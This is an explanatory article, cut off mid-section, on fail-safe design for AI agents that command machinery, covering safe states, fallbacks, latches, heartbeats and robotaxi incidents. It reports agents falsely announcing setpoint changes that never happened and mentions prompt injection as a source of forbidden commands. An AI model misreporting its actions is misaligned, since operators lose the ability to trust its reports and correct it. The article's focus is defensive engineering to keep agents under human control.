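# Fail-safe design for AI agents that control physical equipment

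## What can go wrong when an AI agent commands machinery?

Fail-safe design is the practice of building equipment so that its own failures leave it in a condition that does little or no harm. In train brakes, for example, pressure in the brake pipe keeps the brakes released, so a burst hose stops the train. For most of the practice's history, engineers applied it to machines whose behaviour they could fully describe. Some factories, gas plants and buildings now take commands from AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to choose and issue commands, whether or not a person approves each one. No engineer can fully describe what such a model will do, so whoever connects one to a machine has to decide beforehand what the machine does when the agent stops sending commands, sends conflicting ones or sends a dangerous one.

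### The control hierarchy

Engineers arrange industrial control in layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors, which measure quantities such as temperature and flow, and actuators, which change those quantities and include valves, motors, heaters and fans. A local controller beside the machine connects the two. It is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the actuators many times a second. The program is deterministic, so the same readings and stored values always produce the same output. Much of the controller's work is keeping a quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. If the setpoint is 24 °C, the controller opens the cooling valve further when the room is at 25 °C and closes it a little when the room is at 23 °C.

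The supervisory system sits above the local controllers and consists of the servers and screens from which operators watch a whole line or plant, answer alarms and change setpoints. The company's business network is above that. An agent that issues commands usually joins at the supervisory level, where it can read the same data and send the same changes as an operator. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, still places language models mostly in the business network, with predictive models nearer the machines.

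A separate safety instrumented system runs alongside this stack and shuts equipment down when it detects a hazardous condition. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a set of training slides on the process industry's main safety standard, lists the system's parts as sensors, logic solvers and final elements, such as shut-off valves. When a dedicated thermometer on a heated vessel passes its trip point, for example, the logic solver closes a dedicated valve to cut off the heating fluid. These parts are independent of the ordinary control system so that an error there does not disable the protection against it. But the safety system monitors only a few conditions and usually responds only by shutting equipment down, so a lot of product can spoil and machinery can wear before it acts.

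### How much authority agents have

The damage an agent can do depends on where its output goes. If the agent only advises, a person decides whether to enter the value it recommends. If it writes setpoints, a poor one makes the plant run badly, but the local controller still moves the plant toward it smoothly and within any limits in the controller's own program. If the agent drives actuators, it sets the valve opening or heater power directly, and there is no regulating layer beneath it to compensate for a mistake.

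Most industrial agents still advise the people who run equipment rather than control it themselves. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026) put most deployments in the earliest phase of a slow progression, in which agents compare conditions with thresholds and flag anomalies for an operator to judge. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.) TechTarget likewise describes agents that route work and recommend repairs, and reports that their use in production is limited. Timo Lindfors, a manager at the IT firm Advania, told etn.fi that he knew of no Finnish industrial network in which AI makes changes without human approval, although he was talking about managing the networks, not running the processes on them.

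Suppliers are preparing for wider use of AI agents in industrial plants. Schneider Electric, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents in October 2026 that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while plant staff keep the critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Rockwell Automation's agents propose changes to controller programs, which engineers test before use. iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas* reports that a Rockwell survey of 1,560 manufacturing leaders found AI in 34% of operations. That figure covers AI of any kind, so it gives little indication of how many machines AI controls.

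Language models have so far written setpoints to real equipment in trials. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four reached a pilot in a real building, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies about control, 12 ran only in simulation. Two of the pilot papers describe the same trial, in which a language model that also read heat maps set the air conditioning of a real office for two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, with a reported energy saving of 47.9%. The review covers only peer-reviewed work indexed by the end of March 2026, so it lags behind engineering practice. Since then, *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) has let agents change setpoints on a working air-handling test plant in Korea. *Safety-Gated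 Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) had a model write setpoints to a simulated distillation column every five minutes, with the regulating layer below the model unchanged.

The agents with the most authority over large plants are trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error, normally on a simulator, to maximise a score such as energy saved. At a chemical plant of the Japanese company ENEOS, operators at first reviewed the model's output and typed the accepted values into the control system by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. After a long review period, the team closed the loop, so the values now go directly to the equipment and the plant's response feeds the next decision. Yokogawa, which supplies a similar system, announced in October 2025 that several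 agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Preliminary results in Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* show 10–15% less steam and solvent use and about 5% less power use. Yokogawa did not change the plant's safety functions or its interlocks, the logic that blocks dangerous combinations of actions. In refineries, closed-loop agents issue new setpoints every few minutes, according to the vendor Imubit in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026).

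None of these sources claims that a language model directly controls equipment in a working plant. Control Global's April 2026 article on Yokogawa's products, *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, reports that users are adding generative AI for recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". In a laboratory experiment described in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a model on OpenAI's servers directly set the power of two small heaters. Siemens connects AI models to its PLCs for real-time work such as motion control, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*, but those models run on computers beside the machine.

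### Why a language model is an unusual controller

A PLC finishes each cycle in milliseconds, with little variation. A language model is slower and less consistent because it generates its answer piece by piece, may query several tools, and takes longer when the server is busy. Neubauer and colleagues found response times of seconds to minutes in agent systems, whereas heating and cooling loops need a decision within a few seconds at most. In an emulated version of the two-heater experiment, the researchers paused the plant for 30 seconds at each planning step so that the model could catch up, which is not possible with real heaters.

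A language model can also give different commands in response to identical readings. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and draws from them, and CISA notes that developers usually leave randomness in the draw on purpose. The model's behavior can also change over time if its provider updates it without notice. A single test can show what a deterministic program does with a given input, but a language model needs repeated tests to estimate how often it gives each command. Even a small chance of a dangerous command adds up over many decisions. If, for illustration, an agent decides every five minutes and each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, it makes 288 decisions a day, and the chance of at least one dangerous command is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25%.

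Where the model runs also affects what can go wrong. The studies reviewed by Neubauer and colleagues rely heavily on commercial cloud services, which make the machine depend on an internet connection and another company's servers. Krans and Idzikowski note that local hosting shortens the delay and keeps data inside the plant, but adds cost and complexity. Local hosting also removes the internet link, though a local server can still crash.

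Unlike a PLC, a language-model agent writes accounts of what it has done, and these can be false because they come from the same text-generating process as everything else it produces. In at least four of 14 live runs, Joo and Kim found messages announcing setpoint changes that had never happened. An agent can also be wrong about the state of the plant. Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE had agents supervise a simulated timber dryer and request actions within preset limits while a moisture sensor slowly drifted. According to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*, none of the AI models they tried identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged. An ordinary controller would also have followed the bad sensor, but the danger with an agent is that people expect it to notice the fault and watch less closely themselves.

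### A server room with 16 minutes to spare

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an AI agent on a remote server manages a server room's cooling. Every few minutes, it reads the temperature and server load, then sends a PLC a room setpoint, normally 24 °C, and commands to start or stop the chillers, which supply cold water to the room's air coolers. The room must stay below 32 °C, when servers begin to fail. In the worst case, the agent's last command leaves the chillers off, perhaps because it planned to restart them ten minutes later, and the room warms by 0.5 °C a minute.

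EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users that cites the safety standard IEC 61508-2, gives the name process safety time to the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. For the server room:

(32 °C − 24 °C) ÷ 0.5 °C per minute = 16 minutes

The 16 minutes start at the failure, even if nobody has noticed it, and they have to cover detection, the decision to intervene and the restart of the chillers. If the room starts at 27 °C, there are only 10 minutes. If it starts at 24 °C but a heavier load warms it by 1 °C a minute, there are 8. A robot arm may allow only a fraction of a second to intervene, whereas this room warms by only a quarter of a degree during a 30-second delay in the model's answer. That tolerance for delay is why people consider language-model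 agents for slow processes at all.

The example goes further than published practice. Neubauer and colleagues sort a language model's authority into four levels: advice, drafts that a person reviews, autonomous low-risk commands, and autonomous high-risk commands. Changing a comfort setpoint is low-risk on their scale, but switching equipment on and off in sequence can be high-risk, and no study in their review gave a model that much authority.

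### Lost contact, inconsistency and forbidden commands

The PLC can lose contact with the agent because the network fails, the model's provider has an outage, or the agent's software hangs while its connection stays open. Unless programmed otherwise, the PLC keeps following the last command it received. If that command set the temperature to 24 °C, losing the agent may do no harm for hours, but if it stopped the chillers, the 16 minutes have already started. An answer that comes too late has the same effect on the room as no answer, so when a model's response time varies, it is hard to tell a slow agent from a lost one.

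An agent can also stay in contact but be inconsistent, meaning that its outputs contradict one another or the actual state of the plant. For example, it may report that the chillers are running when it has sent no start command, or move the setpoint from 22 °C to 27 °C and back within a minute although no reading has changed. Each message may look normal to an operator who reads it in isolation, and each command may be within its limits, so a check on single commands will miss the fault.

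The remaining failure is a command that violates a constraint. The command arrives on time and in the right format, but it would change the setpoint to 35 °C, or stop every chiller while the room is at 31 °C. Changes that are harmless individually can also violate a constraint together, as when ten changes of half a degree add up to five degrees. The cause can be bad reasoning, a faulty sensor, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. Such commands are not rare. In Joo and Kim's live runs, the checking software refused 25 of 61 commands, though the researchers had not told the agents the limits in advance.

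These failures can also combine. In the server room's worst case, stopping the chillers might have been acceptable for ten minutes, but it becomes a hazard when no further command arrives. Neubauer and colleagues say that any model that does more than advise needs constraint checks, independent watchdogs and hard-coded fallback controllers, and they found none of these in the prototypes they reviewed. The role of each safeguard is roughly as follows.

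| Failure | In the server room | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lost contact: the agent is silent | Nothing arrives after "chillers off" | Heartbeat: a periodic message that shows the sender is still working and connected |
| Lost contact: the agent is stuck | Messages still arrive, but the agent has stopped processing new readings | Watchdog: an independent timer or monitor that acts when an expected sign of correct operation does not arrive |
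| Constraint violation | The agent requests 35 °C | Command gate: deterministic software that checks every command and refuses those that break a rule |
| Inconsistency with the plant | The agent reports a restart that never happened | Read-back of the value from the equipment, and an audit monitor that compares the agent's account with separate evidence |
| Inconsistent or poor judgement within the limits | The setpoint swings for no reason | Cross-verification: a command goes ahead only if two or more separate agents or checkers accept it |
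| Any of these, once detected | The agent loses control of the cooling | Fallback controller, a simpler controller that takes over, or a safe state, the condition for equipment whose control nobody can trust |
| A hazard that gets past the other safeguards | The room approaches 32 °C | Safety instrumented system, where the site has one |

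## What is a safe state, and when is stopping dangerous?

Detecting a failure helps only if the equipment then moves into a safe state, a condition that does less harm than carrying on. For a conveyor belt, the safe state is usually "off". Switching off a server room's cooling or a taxi in moving traffic can itself be dangerous, so the designer has to choose a safe state for each machine, and sometimes for each task it might be doing when the agent fails.

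### Fail-safe and fail-operational functions

Many nuclear reactors have control rods that are fail-safe in the same way as train brakes. Electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop without anything having to detect the failure or issue a command. The rods then absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, which ends within seconds.

A fail-operational function keeps working after a failure, normally because spare components take over. Some aircraft carry three navigation units and compare their outputs. If one output differs from the other two, the system stops using that unit and keeps running. If the remaining two outputs later differ, the comparison can't show which is right, so the system switches itself off. Engineers use fail-operational designs where there is no safe state to fall back to. These designs are expensive because every part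 that has to survive a failure needs a duplicate, plus logic to choose between the copies.

Many plants need both fail-safe and fail-operational parts. A reactor's fuel still gives off heat after the chain reaction ends, so its control rods can be fail-safe but its cooling has to be fail-operational. Similarly, the agent in the server room can stop at any time without harm as long as something else keeps the room cool, so the cooling needs a backup but the agent doesn't.

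### Five possible defaults

Most fallbacks use one of five defaults, or several in sequence.

| Default | Where it works | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power | A conveyor belt stops | Power is holding something up, cooling it or balancing it, as when an electromagnet on a crane carries scrap metal |
| Hold the last value | A ventilation damper keeps its opening during a two-second network fault | The last command suited only a short period, or conditions change while nobody is in control |
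| Move to a preset value | A traffic-light controller that detects conflicting green signals switches the junction to flashing lights | Conditions differ from those the designer assumed, as when a heater's preset for a mild day leaves pipes to freeze |
| Return to local automatic control | A wall thermostat takes a building's heating back from the agent | The local controller depends on the sensor or actuator that has failed |
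| Hand over to a person | A control-room operator takes over a slow chemical process | The person needs longer to understand and act than the process safety time allows, or many machines need help at once |

Holding the last value needs particular care because a PLC does this unless someone programs it to do otherwise. For a very short fault it is often the best response, since the plant was running acceptably a moment earlier and a sudden change would disturb it. The longer the PLC goes without a new value, the less relevant the old one is to the plant's current state.

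### Which way a valve should fail

The choice of default is easiest to see in a valve powered by compressed air. Air pushes on a diaphragm to move the valve one way, and a spring pushes it the other way. If the air supply or the control signal fails, the spring moves the valve to a position the designer chose in advance.

On the pipe that feeds gas to a furnace, the spring should close the valve, because a valve left open after the flame went out would fill the furnace with unburned gas. On the pipe that feeds cooling water to a vessel where a chemical reaction generates heat, the spring should open the valve, because without cooling the reaction would get hotter and faster. The two valves can be identical apart from the spring. The designer chooses between them by asking whether too much flow or too little would do more damage.

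Sometimes a valve is dangerous whether it fails open or closed. Suppose a vessel needs cooling water, and the water drains into a tank that can overflow. If the valve fails closed, the vessel overheats, and if it fails open, the building can flood. The designer then has to change something else, for instance by adding an overflow drain. People can also disagree about whom the safe state should protect. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut lets people escape a fire but also lets a burglar in.

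Electric valve motors without an added spring or stored charge stop wherever they are when the power fails, so holding the last value becomes the default in hardware as well as in software. Wiring can also reveal failures. Alarm circuits usually carry current all the time, so a broken wire triggers the alarm. An engineer can apply the same principle to an AI agent by letting it keep control only while it sends a regular heartbeat signal. A fallback that waited for the agent to request a takeover would never start if the agent crashed before sending the request.

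### The server room after "chillers off"

In the server room's worst case, the agent goes silent after sending "chillers off", and the room warms by 0.5 °C a minute from 24 °C towards its 32 °C limit. Suppose the PLC's timeout is set so that it detects the silence after three minutes, and the chillers need four minutes from the start command to cool the room.

If the PLC holds the last value, the chillers stay off and the room reaches 32 °C after 16 minutes. Cutting power to the cooling equipment would also leave the chillers off, and it would stop the fans too. A preset setpoint of 24 °C would not help, because the setpoint is already 24 °C and the stop command would still be in force. A preset has to cover every command the agent can give, so here it would have to be "24 °C and all chillers on".

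Handing control to a person works only if that person is close. An engineer who lives 30 minutes away arrives 33 minutes after the agent's last command, when the room has already been too hot for 17 minutes. An operator in the building who needs five minutes to reach the start button would limit the peak temperature to 24 + 0.5 × (3 + 5 + 4) = 30 °C.

Returning to the local thermostat does best. The PLC cancels the agent's stop command, compares the room's temperature with 24 °C and starts the chillers:

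24 °C + 0.5 °C per minute × (3 + 4) minutes = 27.5 °C

Even from a starting temperature of 27 °C, the peak would be 30.5 °C. For this to hold, the thermostat program has to be in the PLC, the sensor and the chillers have to connect to the PLC directly, and none of them can depend on the server that runs the agent. The sensor also has to be accurate. If it reads 5 °C too low, the thermostat will hold the room at 29 °C. In that case, running every chiller at full output regardless of the reading would be safer, and overcooling would mostly waste electricity.

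### Google's cooling system of 2018

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early industrial system of this kind, which Google had been using for several months. From 2016, Google had used an AI system that recommended settings for its data-centre cooling, and operators entered them by hand. The operators found this too laborious and asked for the same energy savings without the manual work. In the newer system, a program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the program chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It then sent those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out.

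Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which acted before a command reached the equipment. With uncertainty estimation, the agent calculated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. Two-layer verification checked the chosen actions first in the cloud, against the operators' constraints, and then against a separate set held by the local control system.

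Two more mechanisms ran continuously. One monitored for violations of the safety constraints, and the other maintained communication between the cloud and the physical plant. The remaining four governed how control was taken away from the agent. If the agent violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. The transfer was smooth, to prevent sudden changes. Conventional on-site rules and heuristics took over whenever the site left AI control. Humans could override the agent at any time.

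Google deliberately confined the agent to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this sacrificed some energy savings for safety and reliability. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, and the company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or report how many times the system entered it, so their article is good evidence of the design but weak evidence of how it behaves in a real failure. The design is still instructive because Google's fallback was the control scheme that its data centres already used, so operators knew how it behaved before the agent arrived.

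### Changing controllers without a jolt

Switching to a fallback can make equipment change abruptly. If the agent has set the room to 27 °C and the thermostat's own setpoint is 24 °C, the target drops by three degrees at once. A controller that opens the cooling valve by 10 percentage points for each degree of error will then open it by a further 30 points. Larger jumps can send pressure surges through pipes or make several machines start together and overload the electrical supply. Control engineers call a switch without such a jump a bumpless transfer.

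The usual method for setpoints is a ramp. The PLC starts from the agent's 27 °C and lowers the target by 0.5 °C a minute, reaching 24 °C after six minutes.

An agent that sets the valve directly needs a different method, because the fallback controller has a memory. A common type of controller adds two terms. One is proportional to the present error, and the other, the integral term, accumulates past errors:

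valve opening = K × error + I

Suppose the agent has the valve at 60%, the room is 2 °C too warm and K is 10 points per degree. The first term contributes 20%. If I is zero because the fallback controller has been idle, the valve drops from 60% to 20% at the switch, even though the room needs cooling. To prevent this, the idle controller keeps recalculating I so that its output matches the actual valve position. In this example, it sets I to 60 − 20 = 40%. The valve then stays at 60% at the switch, and the controller adjusts it normally from there.

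Smooth changes are not always desirable, though. If the agent's last act was to close the valve completely by mistake, a controller that starts from that position starts with the valve wrongly closed. The designer has to decide which quantities may change gradually and which must change at once. In the server room, the setpoint can ramp down over six minutes, but the stop command has to go out immediately because the room warms by half a degree for every minute of delay.

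### Why the safe state should last until someone resets it

An agent that has stopped sending commands often resumes when the network recovers or the server restarts. If the PLC accepts the new commands automatically, an intermittent fault will switch control back and forth. With a link that fails and recovers every four minutes, control could switch 30 times an hour, and repeated starts wear out chiller compressors. The returning agent may also be working from outdated information about the plant. In the server room, it might resume its plan where it left off and switch off the chillers that the thermostat has just started.

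PLC programmers prevent this with a latch, a stored bit that the fallback sets and that stays set after the fault has gone, until a separate reset clears it. A careful design accepts the reset only when the fault is absent and only at the moment the button is pressed, so taping the button down doesn't defeat the latch. The agent must have no way to press the reset button. Emergency stops on machines work similarly. Releasing the red button permits a restart but does not cause one, because somebody may still have an arm in the machine.

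While the latch holds, the agent cannot regain control, but the thermostat keeps regulating the room. Before resetting the latch, the operator should know why the agent lost control and check that the agent's estimate of the plant's state matches current readings. Meanwhile, the PLC can record the agent's commands without carrying them out, so the operator can use them to judge the agent. Control should return to the agent as smoothly as it was removed.

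A spurious trip, meaning a fallback when nothing dangerous was happening, may leave the agent idle until someone comes in on Monday, and staff who lose their energy savings every weekend will be tempted to disable the latch. One compromise is to let the agent resume control automatically after a short loss of contact, say once a day, and require a manual reset after a second loss or any forbidden command. This is reasonable only where the local controller can run the equipment indefinitely.

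### Robotaxis that moved when they should have stayed

Driverless taxi failures show how hard it is to choose a safe state in advance. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the taxi steered right and braked hard but still made contact. It initially stopped, but its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the taxi to pull over out of traffic, which pulled the pedestrian forward. NHTSA puts the distance at about 20 feet (six metres).

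The pull-over was itself a safety feature. Cruise had designed the software to pull over or stay still depending on the type of collision, the point of impact and the apparent severity. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after many collisions, because a stationary car may cause another crash. But the choice depended on the software's assessment of the accident at a moment when that assessment was least reliable.

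A rough calculation shows how sure the software would need to be. Let B be the harm from blocking the lane, D the harm from dragging a person, and p the probability that someone is under or against the car. Staying costs B. Moving costs p × D on average. Moving is therefore better only if

p < B ÷ D

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, to use an invented figure, the car should move only when the chance that it would drag someone is below 1 in 10,000. Few classifiers could reliably estimate a probability that low for a kind of accident that hardly ever appears in their data. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in all 950 affected units and said the update would have kept the car stationary.

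### Robotaxis that stayed when they should have moved

Two years later, stationary robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo obstructed emergency crews. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

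Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a March 2026 city hearing on the outage. City officials said each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, gives the figure as over 1,500 robotaxis, but that confuses stoppages with vehicles. A Waymo spokesperson said just over 800 cars entered the zone, so some stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

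Each of those stops was defensible by itself, since a car that is unsure at a dark junction ought to wait. The trouble was that so many cars needed the same help at once. At the hearing, Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose that all 70 were on duty, served only these 800 cars and took a minute per request. If every car asked at once, the last would wait more than 11 minutes. The city's emergency department met the same bottleneck when it called Waymo's hotline for first responders. It made 31 calls and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of them, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

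Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its managers told the hearing that they had delayed partly so that passengers could finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic. The fleet had a safe state, but the company was slow to use it. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation, which should shorten the queue in the next power cut. An earthquake or a flood may still stop the whole fleet for a different reason. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake.

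The stop in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt. More than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu halted in traffic because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

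Lost contact is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them on the spot. The commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). If the commentary is right, the cars stopped as designed, but the design did not distinguish between a quiet side street and the middle lane of a fast road.

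Chinese regulators responded by freezing new robotaxi licences in April and reviewing the whole industry. Baidu's cars returned to three districts of Wuhan about four months after the stop, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A draft national standard now addresses the suspected cause. According to the July commentary, it would require a car's on-board system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. China plans for the standard to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems*.

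A stationary car still uses energy. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waiting was safe at first, but eventually the cars could no longer drive away. Any safe state that depends on a battery, a tank or a person's patience has a time limit, and the designer needs to know what happens when that limit is reached.

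### Legged robots

An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors leaves a wheeled robot upright. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so the same stop makes it collapse, possibly onto someone nearby.

Locking the joints, which amounts to holding the last value, does not help much. The robot then topples like a pole. If θ₀ is its lean when the joints lock, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, the lean after t seconds is roughly

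θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t ÷ τ), where τ = √(h ÷ g)

For a centre of mass one metre above the ground, τ is about 0.32 seconds, and a lean of 1° grows to 30° in about 1.3 seconds. The formula treats the robot as a single weight on a rigid leg, so the exact figure will differ, but there is no time to call an operator or wait for a language model in the cloud.

If the agent is lost, it is better to leave the balance controller running. The robot stops walking, stands still, bends its legs to lower its body to the floor, and only then cuts power to the motors. Balance has to be fail-operational for the few seconds this takes, so the balance controller must run on the robot and the battery must keep enough charge for the descent. The order changes if a joint has trapped someone's hand, because a slow descent could crush the hand. It may then be better to release that joint immediately, even if the robot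 falls. A single emergency button with one fixed response is therefore a poor fit for such a machine.

### Staged fallback

The robot's descent is a staged fallback, a sequence of safe states in which each later state begins only if the one before it fails or runs out of time. The stages normally run from least to most disruptive. In the server room, returning control to the thermostat uses only some extra energy, whereas shutting down the servers interrupts everyone who uses them.

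A design for the worst case could have the PLC return control to the thermostat after three minutes of silence from the agent. If the room still reaches 28 °C, eight minutes after the agent's last command, a separate thermometer switches on every chiller and calls an operator. Chillers that respond in four minutes will hold the peak to 30 °C. If the chillers do not respond, the room reaches 31 °C at minute 14 and the servers begin an orderly shutdown, which has to finish in the two minutes left. The designer has to set the thresholds by counting back from 32 °C, so that each one leaves time for the next action to work.

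Later stages should depend on fewer working parts than earlier ones. The separate thermometer in the server room bypasses the PLC's program, and shutting down the servers removes the heat source without needing a chiller. Cruise's sequence did the opposite, since the taxi's initial stop needed only brakes, while the pull-over that followed needed correct information about where a person was lying.

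### A safe state for each operating mode

Some equipment needs different fallbacks at different stages of operation. In a chemical reactor that makes one batch at a time, closing every valve and stopping the stirrer is harmless while the vessel is empty, but cooling and stirring have to continue once the ingredients are reacting. In a server room, "start all chillers" is normally the right fallback, but it is dangerous when a technician is repairing one of them. The fallback should then leave that chiller isolated and start the others.

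The PLC therefore needs a signal that indicates which mode applies, and this signal should not come from the agent that the PLC is about to remove from control. It can come from a key switch that the technician turns, a position sensor on a door or the PLC's own record of the batch. If the mode is uncertain, the designer can set the default to a response that would be tolerable in every mode. For a car that has just hit something it cannot identify, that means staying still until a person has looked underneath.

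### Limits on how many units stop at once

A safe state that works for one machine can fail when hundreds enter it together. If each of 800 cars had an independent 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, eight would need it on average, and more than 20 would need it in fewer than one minute in 10,000. A team of 20 could cope with that. But in a citywide blackout, the chances are no longer independent, because the same outage affects many cars at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

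An operator can estimate the number of simultaneous stops that its staff can handle. If k people each deal with a request in s minutes, and no machine should wait longer than T minutes, the limit is about

N = k × T ÷ s

With 70 assistants, one minute per request and a tolerable wait of two minutes, N is 140, well below the 800 cars that entered San Francisco's blackout. The operator can hire more people, put fewer cars in the area, or make the cars need less help, which is the approach Waymo took in its software update. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

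The operator should apply the limit before anything fails, by restricting how many machines are exposed to the same cause of failure. The limit must not forbid a machine to stop, because a car with failed brakes has to stop even if 140 others already have. Ahead of a storm in November 2026, Waymo tracked the weather and reduced its fleet before pausing the service, according to company statements in The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, but a tow truck can handle two stranded cars.

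Factories can apply the same limit by dividing machines between separate servers and networks, and by installing software updates on a few machines at a time. Machines also need to restart at different times. If the server room has four chillers and the PLC starts them 30 seconds apart to avoid overloading the power supply, the last one starts 90 seconds after the first. That delay adds at most 0.75 °C to the peak temperature, and the designer has to include it in the 16 minutes.

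## How does the equipment notice that the agent has gone silent?

When a PLC receives no messages, the agent may have crashed, the network may have failed, or the agent may have nothing to change. On a quiet night the server room can go an hour without needing a new setpoint, but three minutes of silence after "chillers off" could be the start of an emergency. Engineers therefore make the agent send a heartbeat at regular intervals, even when it has no command to give, so that a missing message always means something has failed.

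### A heartbeat, step by step

In the server room, the exchange could work like this:

1. Every 60 seconds, the agent sends the PLC a short message.
2. The message carries a sequence number, one higher than the last. The PLC ignores any number it has already seen, so a faulty network device that repeats an old message cannot make a dead agent look alive.
3. The message also carries a timestamp. The PLC rejects anything more than, say, 30 seconds old.
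4. If the message passes these checks, the PLC restarts a countdown of 180 seconds.
5. If the countdown reaches zero, the PLC stops accepting the agent's commands, sets the latch and starts the fallback.

The PLC should treat a garbled heartbeat as a missing one. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon's account of a large failure at its cloud business, AWS, in October 2025, shows what can happen otherwise. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account service if that service failed to respond. During the outage, the service responded with invalid answers, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

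The timer has to run in the PLC, because a monitoring program on the agent's server may lose power or its network connection along with the agent. The PLC's countdown can reach zero without any outside message.

It also matters which part of the agent's software sends the heartbeat. An agent runs a decision loop, in which it reads the sensors, queries the model, checks the answer and sends any command. Programmers often give the heartbeat to a separate background process, because that keeps it regular. But if the loop crashes, the background process can go on sending heartbeats for days. The loop itself should send the heartbeat, as the last step of each completed cycle. (An agent can also complete its cycles while working from frozen readings, which is a job for a watchdog.)

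Timestamps are reliable only if the agent's clock and the PLC's clock agree. If the agent's clock runs two minutes fast, a message that spent two minutes in a queue looks new. The PLC can avoid this by sending a counter with its sensor readings and requiring the agent to copy the latest value into every heartbeat. The PLC records when it issued each value, so it can measure the age of the reply on its own clock. A correct reply also shows that the connection works in both directions.

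### The timing condition

A heartbeat protects the equipment only if the whole response fits into the process safety time:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < process safety time

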